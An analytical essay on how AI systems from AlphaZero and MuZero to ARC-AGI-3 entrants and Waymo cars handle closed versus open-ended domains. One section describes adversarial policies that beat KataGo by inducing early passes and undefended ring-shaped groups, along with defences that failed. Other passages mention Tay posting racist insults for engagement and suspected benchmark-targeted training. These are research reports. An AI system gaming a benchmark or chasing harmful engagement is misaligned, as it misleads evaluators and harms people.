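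Regularity in a domain helps a network only if the training data reveal it. Manhattan's streets were the same for all three taxi networks, but training on the shortest routes did not show what to do after a wrong turn. Data can have good *coverage* in this sense without including every possible case. Othello-GPT still predicted legal moves when a quarter of the possible games were left out of its training, and it did so even for boards that cannot occur in play, because the same rules applied to them. In an open-ended domain, designers cannot be sure that they have covered every kind of situation, so a system also needs a way to correct its model later.

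In 2024 the computer scientists Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton gave a general reason for this, called the *big world hypothesis*. In many problems, the world is so much larger than the agent that no amount of training would let it store the best way of acting. More computing power does not necessarily remove the gap, because the world also contains other people and their computers. The agent therefore has to approximate, and it often does better if it keeps learning.

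Continued learning can help even when the rules of the world never change. Suppose a baker sells 100 loaves a day for half the year and 40 a day for the other half, and her forecasting program can store only one number. If the number is fixed, the best compromise is 70, which is wrong by 30 every day. If the program moves its number halfway towards each day's sales, it is wrong by 60 on the day the season changes, by 30 the next day and by less than one loaf within a week. A program with room for two numbers and a calendar could learn this pattern permanently, but real sales have more causes than any program can store.

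Like Jaeger, Javed and Sutton start from the premise that no algorithm can contain the world, but they conclude that machines should keep learning, not that they must fail. Their hypothesis is more a challenge to the usual practice of fixing a language model's parameters after training. Such a model can still use new information in its input, but it may lose track of a long series of changes, as the StateBench results show.

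The baker can easily correct her mistakes because she learns the day's sales every evening and loses little if she bakes too many loaves. Correction is even easier in a game, where a program can practise against itself.

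## Board games from Deep Blue to MuZero

In December 2017 Google DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself. It started with the rules but no examples of good play. Every step of its learning depends on these games being closed in some way.

### How AlphaZero learns

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes a position as input. It outputs *p*, a probability for each possible move, and *v*, an estimate of how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

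Before each move, the program runs a *tree search*, which used 800 simulations per move in training. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position. It favours moves to which the network gives a high probability, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves the search has rarely tried. When the line reaches a position that is new to the search, the network estimates its value, which counts towards the average for each move along the line. The share of simulations that began with each move gives a new set of probabilities, π.

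Suppose the network gives a knight move 70% and a rook move 30%, but the search finds that the knight move loses a piece three turns later. The search might then run 100 simulations on the knight move and 700 on the rook move, so π corrects the network's first guess to 12.5% for the knight and 87.5% for the rook.

The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the result *z*, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the network's parameters *θ* to reduce

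(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The squared term penalises bad estimates of the result. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player lost, this term is 1.44. The sum over moves pulls *p* towards π, so next time the network will favour the rook before any search. The last term keeps the parameters small. A better network makes the next search better, which gives the network better probabilities to copy.

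AlphaZero needs to see the whole board and know exactly what each move does in order to look ahead, and it needs an undisputed result to learn from each game. It also needs a simulator because it learns from so many games. It played 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training, about 1,360 a second, on 5,000 of Google's AI chips. A shopkeeper who tested one price a day would need about 120,000 years to run as many trials, and her customers would change during that time.

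In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the leading chess program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and the leading shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. *Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a method can be both general and strong. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, so although the learning method was general, each network could play only one game.

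### What the programs could do without

| Program | What people gave it | What it did without |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | Rules of chess and a hand-written framework for scoring positions | |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Rules of Go and tens of thousands of human games | A hand-written scoring formula |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Rules of Go | Human games |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Rules of chess, shogi or Go | Adjustments for a particular game |
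| MuZero (2019) | Games to practise on | Rules for looking ahead |
| Ataraxos (2025) | Rules and a fast simulator of the board game Stratego | Sight of the opponent's pieces |

From Deep Blue to AlphaZero, the games stayed closed in all seven respects that separate chess from running a shop, but the way programs acquired knowledge changed. Nobody had found good hand-written rules for judging Go positions, so AlphaGo learned from human games before it played against itself. It beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and beat that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to zero. Leaving out human knowledge did not make the player weaker, but it required a domain where the program could practice almost without limit.

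MuZero was the first program in this line to do without a property of the domain itself, its known rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules in the tree search with a learned world model. One part of the network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers. Another predicts how those numbers would change after a given move, and what reward would follow. A third produces move probabilities and a value, as in AlphaZero. The network is trained only to predict moves, values and rewards accurately, so the numbers do not have to describe the whole board.

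MuZero matched AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi. Its learned model of Go worked as well as the exact rules even when MuZero searched for ten seconds a move, about 100 times as long as in training. This is more evidence against step 4 of the encoding objection, the claim that coping requires a complete encoding, because nobody gave MuZero a full description of the game and its training didn't require it to form one.

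MuZero also learned 57 Atari video games. In the median game, it scored about 20 times as high as human testers, with random play counted as zero. It trained on 20 billion frames of each game, more than ten years of play at 60 frames a second. Looking ahead helped less than in Go, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate. MuZero did not have the rules, but it practised on software that applied them perfectly and kept score.

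MuZero's method did not cover games with hidden information, such as poker. The best move in chess depends only on the position, but in poker it also depends on what the player would have done with other cards. A player who bets only on strong hands reveals them by betting, so she sometimes has to bluff, and how often she should bluff depends on how she plays her strong hands.

Programs mastered two-player poker by tracking every hand a player might hold, of which there are only 52 × 51 / 2 = 1,326. *Student of Games* (2021) combined such reasoning with self-play and search in one algorithm that played chess, Go, poker and the detective game Scotland Yard. But in Stratego each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, too many to track in this way. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) described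 DeepNash, a DeepMind program that therefore played without looking ahead. DeepNash reached the level of human experts but did not surpass the best.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) made looking ahead possible again in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. Their program, Ataraxos, uses a second network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces, then samples several likely arrangements and tries out its moves against each. It won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history. Training it cost a few thousand dollars, while earlier efforts had cost millions.

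When some pieces were hidden, the program relied on its simulator in a new way, to train a network that guessed where they were. The network could learn because self-play reveals the pieces' actual positions. A shopkeeper, by contrast, rarely finds out what her rivals were planning. Sokota and colleagues expect their approach to work for many problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed".

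Speed also mattered in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026), which describes a program that plays Generals.io, a real-time online war game with hidden information. After seven days of training on four graphics chips, the program beat the game's two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Its simulator can produce more than 40 million frames a second on one such chip.

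These programs show that a machine can succeed without hand-written knowledge, known rules and full information, but they all relied on a simulator, a fixed goal, results that were easy to check and unchanging rules. Their success is therefore weak evidence about domains where practice is slow and results are disputed.

### KataGo and the circular groups

Even a closed domain can contain situations that a program has not learned to handle. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which was trained by a method similar to AlphaZero's. These *adversaries* played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could run its network to predict its replies.

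The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. After Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule, a new adversary found a deeper weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The adversary got KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group, and KataGo did not defend it until the stones could no longer be saved.

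Training this adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. But it lost to amateurs, who defended their groups normally. Human experts could copy its strategy to beat several superhuman Go programs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three remedies:

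- **Practice on known traps.** KataGo's developer had added positions with such rings to its training. The improved versions defended well against the original adversary, but a new one beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games, with a different trick. Another beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games by making larger rings, even though KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** The researchers alternately trained KataGo and an adversary for nine rounds. The last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move. A separately trained one won 81% at 512 positions, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power.
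- **A different kind of network.** They trained a professional-level Go program with another network design, in case the usual one was causing the problem. It fell for the rings too.

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions where it misjudges groups. The taxi networks trained only on shortest routes had a similar problem, since their training data contained no wrong turns. The rules of Go specify every position, but there are about 10¹⁷² of them, and self-play reaches only a tiny, unrepresentative share.

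KataGo's misjudgment of rings strengthens the weak extrapolation objection, because an excellent record in ordinary play did not reveal it, even within the same game. It does not support the strong encoding objection, because the rules gave KataGo everything it needed to judge rings correctly, and it beat top professionals despite this weakness. How much such a weakness matters depends on whether someone is looking for it. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for one in Ataraxos and knew the program would not adapt to him, but a person playing 20 games searches far less thoroughly than a trained adversary.

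### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson had argued since 2008 about "foom", Yudkowsky's idea that a single AI might improve itself from modest ability to far beyond everyone else within weeks or hours. Hanson expected progress to come from many organisations and to depend on a large stock of accumulated knowledge.

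Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted the new program as evidence for his side of the debate. AlphaGo Zero used none of the Go knowledge that people had built up over centuries. It reached a superhuman level after three days of self-play and later became the strongest version of AlphaGo up to that time. One laboratory had built it, with a simpler design than earlier versions. Computer Go had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to far surpassing all of them in about two years, without any AI improving itself.

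Yudkowsky conceded that Go is "a closed system allowing for self-play", but noted that people had still needed centuries to learn it. He suggested that Hanson's side would now have to assume that the wider world contains many facts that even a very fast AI could not learn quickly. He proposed writing that assumption down and watching for evidence against it.

Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. Software that does many different things usually combines such tools in complicated ways, and he thought the human brain probably did too. A single success with a simple tool was therefore little evidence either way. He thought progress averaged over all domains had been slow enough that human-level AI might take centuries.

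Hanson had a point that AlphaGo Zero was only weak evidence against his view, which also predicted that a simple tool would occasionally triumph in a narrow domain. But it did count a little, because it showed that such a tool could replace a large body of human knowledge instead of having to be combined with it.

Later events gave each side some support. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the predictions both men made between 2008 and 2013, notes that GPT-4 and similar models, which are far more general than any game program, learned from a large share of everything people have written. This favours Hanson's view that human knowledge matters. The review also favours him on computing power, which Yudkowsky had expected to matter much less than better algorithms, and on how easily one project's advances spread to others.

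Yudkowsky was closer to right than Hanson about generality. He later argued that Hanson's view did not allow for a system like GPT-3, in which one fairly simple design handles many subjects. The review agrees that such designs work across domains, but found no clear prediction of this from him in the original debate. Hanson's "centuries" also look far too pessimistic now that the same kind of model can translate, write software and prove theorems. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said he would like to see examples of single large innovations that greatly improved a system. Language models are a candidate, although they also depended on many smaller improvements.

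These models still leave the assumption Yudkowsky wanted people to watch largely untested, because they learned centuries of human knowledge from what people had written down rather than rediscovering it by thinking fast.

### The doubts of 2018

Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) reports why several researchers doubted that AlphaZero's methods would extend beyond games. Each researcher pointed to a different property that makes games a closed domain, so each doubt can be tested separately against later programs.

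Noam Brown, who had helped build a champion poker program, said that most strategic situations in real life involve hidden information and that AI researchers had neglected it. The program Ataraxos has since overcome the problem of hidden information in one of the hardest board games that has it, but it needed a simulator that reveals what was hidden.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, warned of a huge difference between a perfect model of an environment and a learned one, especially when reality is complex. Less than two years later, MuZero's learned model worked as well as a perfect one in Go. Search helped less in Atari games, which fits his warning better, and those games are still far simpler than a street or a shop.

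Chelsea Finn, who worked on robot arms, observed that all these successes came in settings that a computer could simulate perfectly. She said a simulated arm could learn the basic physics, but learning to screw on a bottle cap also took practice in the real world. Her observation is still true of every program from AlphaZero to Ataraxos.

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, called games "a very, very unusual thing" and stressed their clear goals. Scoring a win as +1 is easy, but a self-driving car's goal has to balance speed against the law and people's lives. His example of a badly chosen goal was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot meant to engage people on Twitter. Tay learned to post racist insults because they drew the most engagement, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day. Language models have since avoided part of the problem because they can learn to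 predict text without anyone defining a good answer, but their developers still have to decide which answers to reward afterwards.

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, warned against making too much of victories over people, because people are not very good at games. His remark also weakens Yudkowsky's comparison between three days and several centuries, because if human brains are poorly suited to Go, a machine that learns it faster will not necessarily learn other things faster.

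Quanta Magazine also reported that DeepMind had suggested its self-play techniques might help predict how proteins fold, and that Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI thought chatbots might train by talking to themselves. Researchers made enormous progress on both problems, but mainly with methods other than self-play. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020 after learning from structures that scientists had measured in laboratories, and chatbots became fluent by learning from text that people had written.

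### What later systems kept

In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, links several current AI systems directly to AlphaGo. He calls AlphaProof AlphaGo's closest descendant. AlphaProof combines AlphaZero's method with a language model to search for mathematical proofs, which resemble games in that a computer can check each step. Hassabis also credits AlphaGo with inspiring AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms, and says that the latest Gemini models use some of the same techniques to reason.

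These systems kept the cycle of trying something, scoring the result and making successful choices more likely. Their knowledge of what words mean, how people behave and what a shop is for, which board games could never have supplied, came mostly from human text. Today's leading models resemble AlphaGo more than AlphaZero because they first imitate people and then improve by trial and error, mainly on tasks where a computer can check the result.

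AlphaGo's most famous move, the 37th in its second game against Lee Sedol, surprised professionals and helped win the game. Hassabis thinks true creativity is still missing and that a system would have to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go to have it. Self-play alone could not train a program to do that, because no rule defines success.

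## Games whose rules are not given: ARC-AGI-3

AlphaZero started with the rules of its games, and MuZero needed billions of frames of practice to learn to play without them. People can often learn a simple, unfamiliar game within minutes. François Chollet, who had warned in 2018 against overstating the significance of AI's victories over people, designed a series of tests around this difference in learning speed.

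### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a fixed task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can raise it by building their own knowledge into a program, or by training the program on so much data that few cases are new to it. Two chess players may be equally strong even though one needed a year of practice and the other ten. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much it practised.

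His first test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles that show a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. By July 2026 the best language models scored over 90% on this test and on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2.

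Video games are a more demanding test because the player also has to find out what to do. In 2026 Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, and his colleagues argued that AI still could not learn to play an unfamiliar one. According to NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, they found a weakness in each of the main methods. Programs that learn by trial and error can fail when only the colours on the screen change. Programs that look ahead need a fast, accurate simulator, which most modern games do not offer. Language models had played well-known games successfully, but often with software that people had written for the particular game. Togelius and his colleagues wanted an AI that could learn a new game in about the time a skilled person takes, perhaps tens of hours.

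They added that an AI unable to handle a new video game is unlikely to cope with the real world. That is reasonable, but an AI that can handle new games may still be unable to run a shop.

### How the test works

Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It has 135 small games, each on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the option of clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. An AI model is told only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win.

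The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the designers tried to keep the games unfamiliar. They used no words, numbers or cultural symbols such as green for "go", and relied only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. They also compared the games in pairs, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Random play had to fail on nearly every level, although it could sometimes win the easy first one.

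The ARC Prize Foundation recorded 486 members of the public playing 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. So ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If *h* is the median number of actions among people who finished a level, and an AI takes *a* actions, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a small allowance for beating the median. An AI that takes 20 actions where people take 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. Only actions that affect the game are counted, so thinking does not lower the score.

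The scoring is demanding for people too. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the 25 public games.

### Learning one game

One of the games is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize makes public only its code, tu93, because its longer, informal name could give away the goal or the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how OpenAI's model learned it in a version of the test where it could write and run programs:

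1. Astra first worked out how to move around and wrote a program to find routes through the maze.
2. It discovered how combat worked and wrote a second program with those rules.
3. It wrote a third program to model how the patrols moved.
4. It used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen.

In a closed domain such as chess, people usually supply the simulator. Here Astra built its own after finding out how the game worked. Human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize does not compare this version with human play.

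In the official tests Astra had to rely on written notes, and it invented a compact notation for them. In a game called s5i5, where clicking controls changes the length of coloured mechanisms, one plan listed the changes in order as "extend8 to 3; retract10 to 2; shorten8 to 1", with 8 and 10 standing for colours. In another game, a note recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, the direction the player faced, and that the player was carrying nothing.

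These notes resemble the facts and rules that Terry Winograd wrote by hand for SHRDLU's world of blocks, except that Astra worked out its notes by playing. They count against any version of the encoding objection in which people must supply the encoding. They do not show that a machine could do the same in an open-ended domain, because the designers wrote each game as a computer program, so a complete set of rules existed for Astra to find.

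### From below 1% to 100%

At launch, the best language model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Scores then rose quickly. The December figures below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard set-up | With the developer's context handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
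| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

With OpenAI's context handling, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median includes only people who finished the level.

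Astra was much less cost-efficient. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed. Chollet's definition concerns learning efficiency, and ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of that, how much experience of a new game a player needs.

### What the model may remember

The two columns of scores differ in the *harness*, the software around a model that controls what it sees and remembers. In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only what it writes in its visible replies. OpenAI found that this harness discarded GPT-5.6's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

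OpenAI's set-up keeps the private reasoning and summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, this raised GPT-5.6's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model generated about a sixth as much text. Astra scored 96.7% with this set-up even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its score in the standard set-up at maximum effort.

ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of special software. Before launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the games and then tried them on others. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and zero on another. Without it, the model scored zero on both. The researchers' knowledge gave the model skill at some games, as Chollet's argument predicts, but that skill did not carry over to the rest.

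OpenAI's settings differ because they contain no information about the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% in OpenAI's set-up with GPT-5.6's 7.8% in the standard one. Astra was far ahead in both set-ups. It scored 62.7% to GPT-5.6's 7.8% in the standard set-up, and 99.9% to roughly 30% in OpenAI's, according to a company estimate quoted by the forum commenter intenex.

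The standard set-up is useful for comparing models under identical conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with it. The higher score is more informative about whether a machine can learn an unfamiliar game. A person remembers her thoughts from one move to the next, and erasing them would be a poor way to test her ability to learn.

### Practice before the test

The scoring formula counts actions in the new game but not earlier practice on similar games. A developer could generate thousands of small puzzle games and train a model on them, and the model would then need few actions in the test. Its skill would again come from training data, although a model that had learned to explore any small game would have gained a more general ability than skill at one game.

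ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its first two tests. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number in an ARC puzzle even though the prompt had not said which number stood for which colour, which suggests that its training included many such puzzles. In an interview quoted in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, Chollet called the approach "preemptive brute forcing". He expected laboratories to do the same with ARC-AGI-3, though it would be harder and more expensive.

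There is some evidence that Claude Opus 5 was trained on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, on which Opus 5 improved much less than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on that type of puzzle, though he can't tell what data Anthropic used.

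Nobody has published a similar comparison for GPT-6 Astra. Its near-perfect score came from games that OpenAI's developers had not seen, and these private games were designed to differ from the public ones. Memorising solutions therefore probably does not explain the score, but extensive practice on the genre might. People also have relevant practice, from years of handling objects and often from playing video games.

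ARC Prize's public competition shows how much targeted work can achieve. Entrants may design systems specifically for ARC-AGI-3, and the winning programs can run without an internet connection. In a 2025 preview contest with three hidden games, the best entry scored 12.58%. It learned which actions changed the screen and tried those, relying on chance to win. In December 2026, the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%.

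### Closed games and moving goals

ARC Prize called Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but did not call the model AGI. It wrote that the games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals" and do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

Unlike chess players, ARC-AGI-3 players start without knowing the rules or the goal. But both are fixed, so a player who works them out can rely on them. There are few actions, a computer can check success at once, and nothing moves while the player thinks. Samothrakis and colleagues had proposed games whose rules change without warning, which would be a harder test. Finding a goal that a designer has hidden also differs from deciding which goal is worth pursuing, which Jaeger believes no algorithm can do.

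Whether the statement is a retreat depends partly on what the foundation had promised. Before the launch, ARC Prize described "open-ended innovation and discovery" as something only humans could do. The technical paper called the gap between AI and human-level AGI a moving target that would require new tests, and its description of the games made their limits clear. These earlier statements are good grounds for treating the games' closed-endedness as a known limit.

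The publicity was less cautious. Semafor reported the foundation's claim under the headline *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, and Chollet said any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI. The paper also presented the games as requiring players to navigate "unknown unknowns". Anyone who took scores below 1% as evidence that AI could not adapt to new situations should take scores near 100% as evidence that it can, at least in small games with fixed rules.

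ARC Prize has revised one forecast. Before launch, it expected AI to keep using actions less efficiently than people, needing much more exploration even in games it could solve. It now reports that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Chollet reviewed the post containing this correction. His other forecast, that laboratories would raise their scores by preparing for the test, is harder to judge because they have not disclosed how they trained their models.

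The results also make the broad form of Togelius's claim out of date, since AI can now learn some unfamiliar games. They do not meet his stricter standard, because people usually spent less than ten minutes on an ARC-AGI-3 game, not tens of hours. OpenAI cites a case closer to that standard, in which GPT-5.6 beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a commercial game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, so the model could have read a great deal about the original.

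ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether AI can create new ideas instead of applying known ones. This will be harder to score than a maze. People will have to judge the answers unless the designers specify in advance what counts as a good idea, which would make part of the domain closed again.

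## Driverless cars and household robots

In 2003 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, announced a race for driverless vehicles. Deep Blue's chess victory helped inspire the race, as Urmson, Baker and colleagues recall in *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (2009). Unlike chess, driving on public roads is open-ended, and the people who tried to bring the technology from the race to public roads made predictions with specific dates, so the history is a good test of the extrapolation objection.

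### The race on the air base

In DARPA's first race for driverless vehicles, in 2004, the best vehicle covered 7.4 miles of a 142-mile desert course. A year later, five vehicles finished a similar course. In 2007 DARPA held the Urban Challenge on the streets of a disused air force base in Victorville, California. Eleven robots had to drive 52 miles in traffic with one another and about 50 human-driven cars, and six of them finished. The winner was Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe that Carnegie Mellon University had converted with General Motors and other companies.

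The race was less closed than chess, because no robot could predict with certainty what the other drivers would do. But it had no pedestrians, traffic lights, hostile drivers or heavy traffic.

Boss relied mostly on hand-written knowledge. Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, describe its model of the world as a map of lanes, a grid of fixed obstacles and a list of rectangles for moving vehicles. Boss classified an object as a vehicle if it had recently detected the object moving in a lane or parking lot. It would therefore wait as long behind a barrel as behind a stopped car.

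The programmers knew they could not foresee everything, so they added a recovery system. Whenever a plan failed, Boss tried another and accepted a little more risk. If it had moved less than a metre in five minutes, it made a small random movement. During a qualifying run, Boss stirred up a cloud of dust, mistook it for a solid obstacle and moved back and forth for about a minute until it detected that the space was empty. It had no concept of dust and still got past, which counts against the claim that coping requires a complete encoding. In the final, the recovery system activated 17 times.

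The team acknowledged that its own testing had a weakness, because it is too easy to "teach to the test" and build a system that passes every prepared scenario but fails in a more varied world.

### Forecasts for 2020

Chris Urmson and his co-authors ended their 2009 article by saying that the question was no longer whether vehicles would become autonomous but when. Congress had already asked for a third of the military's ground vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, a target the military missed by a wide margin. Urmson later led Google's self-driving car project. In a 2015 talk he said that his elder son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure the boy wouldn't need one. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year.

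Neither happened, but the forecasters' timing was about right for one sunny, carefully mapped area. IIHS, a safety institute funded by American insurers, reports in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. IIHS adds that no car can yet drive itself under all conditions, so the forecasters were wrong by many years about roads in general.

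### The long tail

Most miles of driving are alike. The difficulty is the *long tail*, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common, such as a mattress on the road or a police officer waving cars through a red light.

If a dangerous situation occurs on average once every million miles, engineers need about 100 million miles of driving to collect 100 examples. Boss drove about 1,900 miles in development, so it had about a 0.2% chance of encountering the situation. An American who drives 13,500 miles a year would need about 7,400 years to see it 100 times. Waymo has reported that its fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, and at that rate it would take about 25 weeks.

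A large fleet does not solve the whole problem, because there are always rarer situations. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of situation that each occur once in a million miles, and 100,000 kinds that each occur once in 100 million. A car will meet a situation from each group every 1,000 miles on average. After 10 million miles, the fleet has almost certainly met every kind in the first group, but only about 10% of the kinds in the second. A car will still meet a kind of situation new to the fleet about every 1,100 miles.

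A system that has to see each kind of situation many times would therefore improve quickly at first and then very slowly. A system that generalises can do better, because a car that has learned to avoid mattresses may also avoid a sofa the first time it encounters one. The length of the delay depends largely on how far the system generalises, which nobody could have measured on the air base.

### Narrowing the task and broadening the system

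Companies put driverless cars into service sooner partly by making the task more closed. A driverless service has an *operational design domain*, the stated places and conditions in which the car may drive itself, and California's regulators approve each extension. In a January 2026 letter to the state, Waymo cites a November 2025 approval that added areas including San Diego and Sacramento. Detailed maps also give the car the locations of lanes and signals in advance, so it can focus on whatever differs from the map.

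Urmson's team had used a similar map for Boss, reasoning that city streets seldom change shape. They also recommended letting a car ask people for help. Boss might have asked three times in the final, which they estimated would have saved it about 15 minutes. Waymo's cars now have remote support staff who, the company says, advise the cars but do not steer them.

The systems also became more general. The 2009 article had predicted that models that are "difficult to explicitly encode" would need machine learning. Networks now learn to recognise pedestrians and traffic cones from labelled examples. They can learn to predict what a cyclist will do next without labels, because the rest of the recording shows what the cyclist did.

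In 2018 Waymo researchers trained a network called ChauffeurNet on 30 million examples of human driving, about 60 days of driving in total, and found that imitation alone did not make it reliable. Good drivers rarely drift out of their lane, so the recordings contained few examples of how to get back. The taxi networks trained on the shortest routes through Manhattan had the same gap in their data. The Waymo researchers filled it by altering the recordings to push the car off course and by adding simulated collisions for the network to learn to avoid.

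Simulators can also let driving software practise a once-in-a-million-miles situation thousands of times a day. In February 2026, Waymo described a simulator that generates scenes its cars have never recorded, such as a tornado. But simulated practice helps only if the simulated people and vehicles behave realistically, and nobody can check that directly for events too rare to have been recorded.

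### How safely Waymo's cars drive

By late 2026 Waymo operated in 13 areas of the United States (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026) and gave more than half a million rides a week. Its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, and Waymo compares their crashes over that distance with those of people driving in the same cities.

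| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. The figures count crashes regardless of fault. The company adjusted the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raised the human injury figure because people do not report every crash to the police. About one person dies for every 80 million miles of driving in the United States, so even this distance is too short to usefully compare deaths alone.

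The IIHS independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher.

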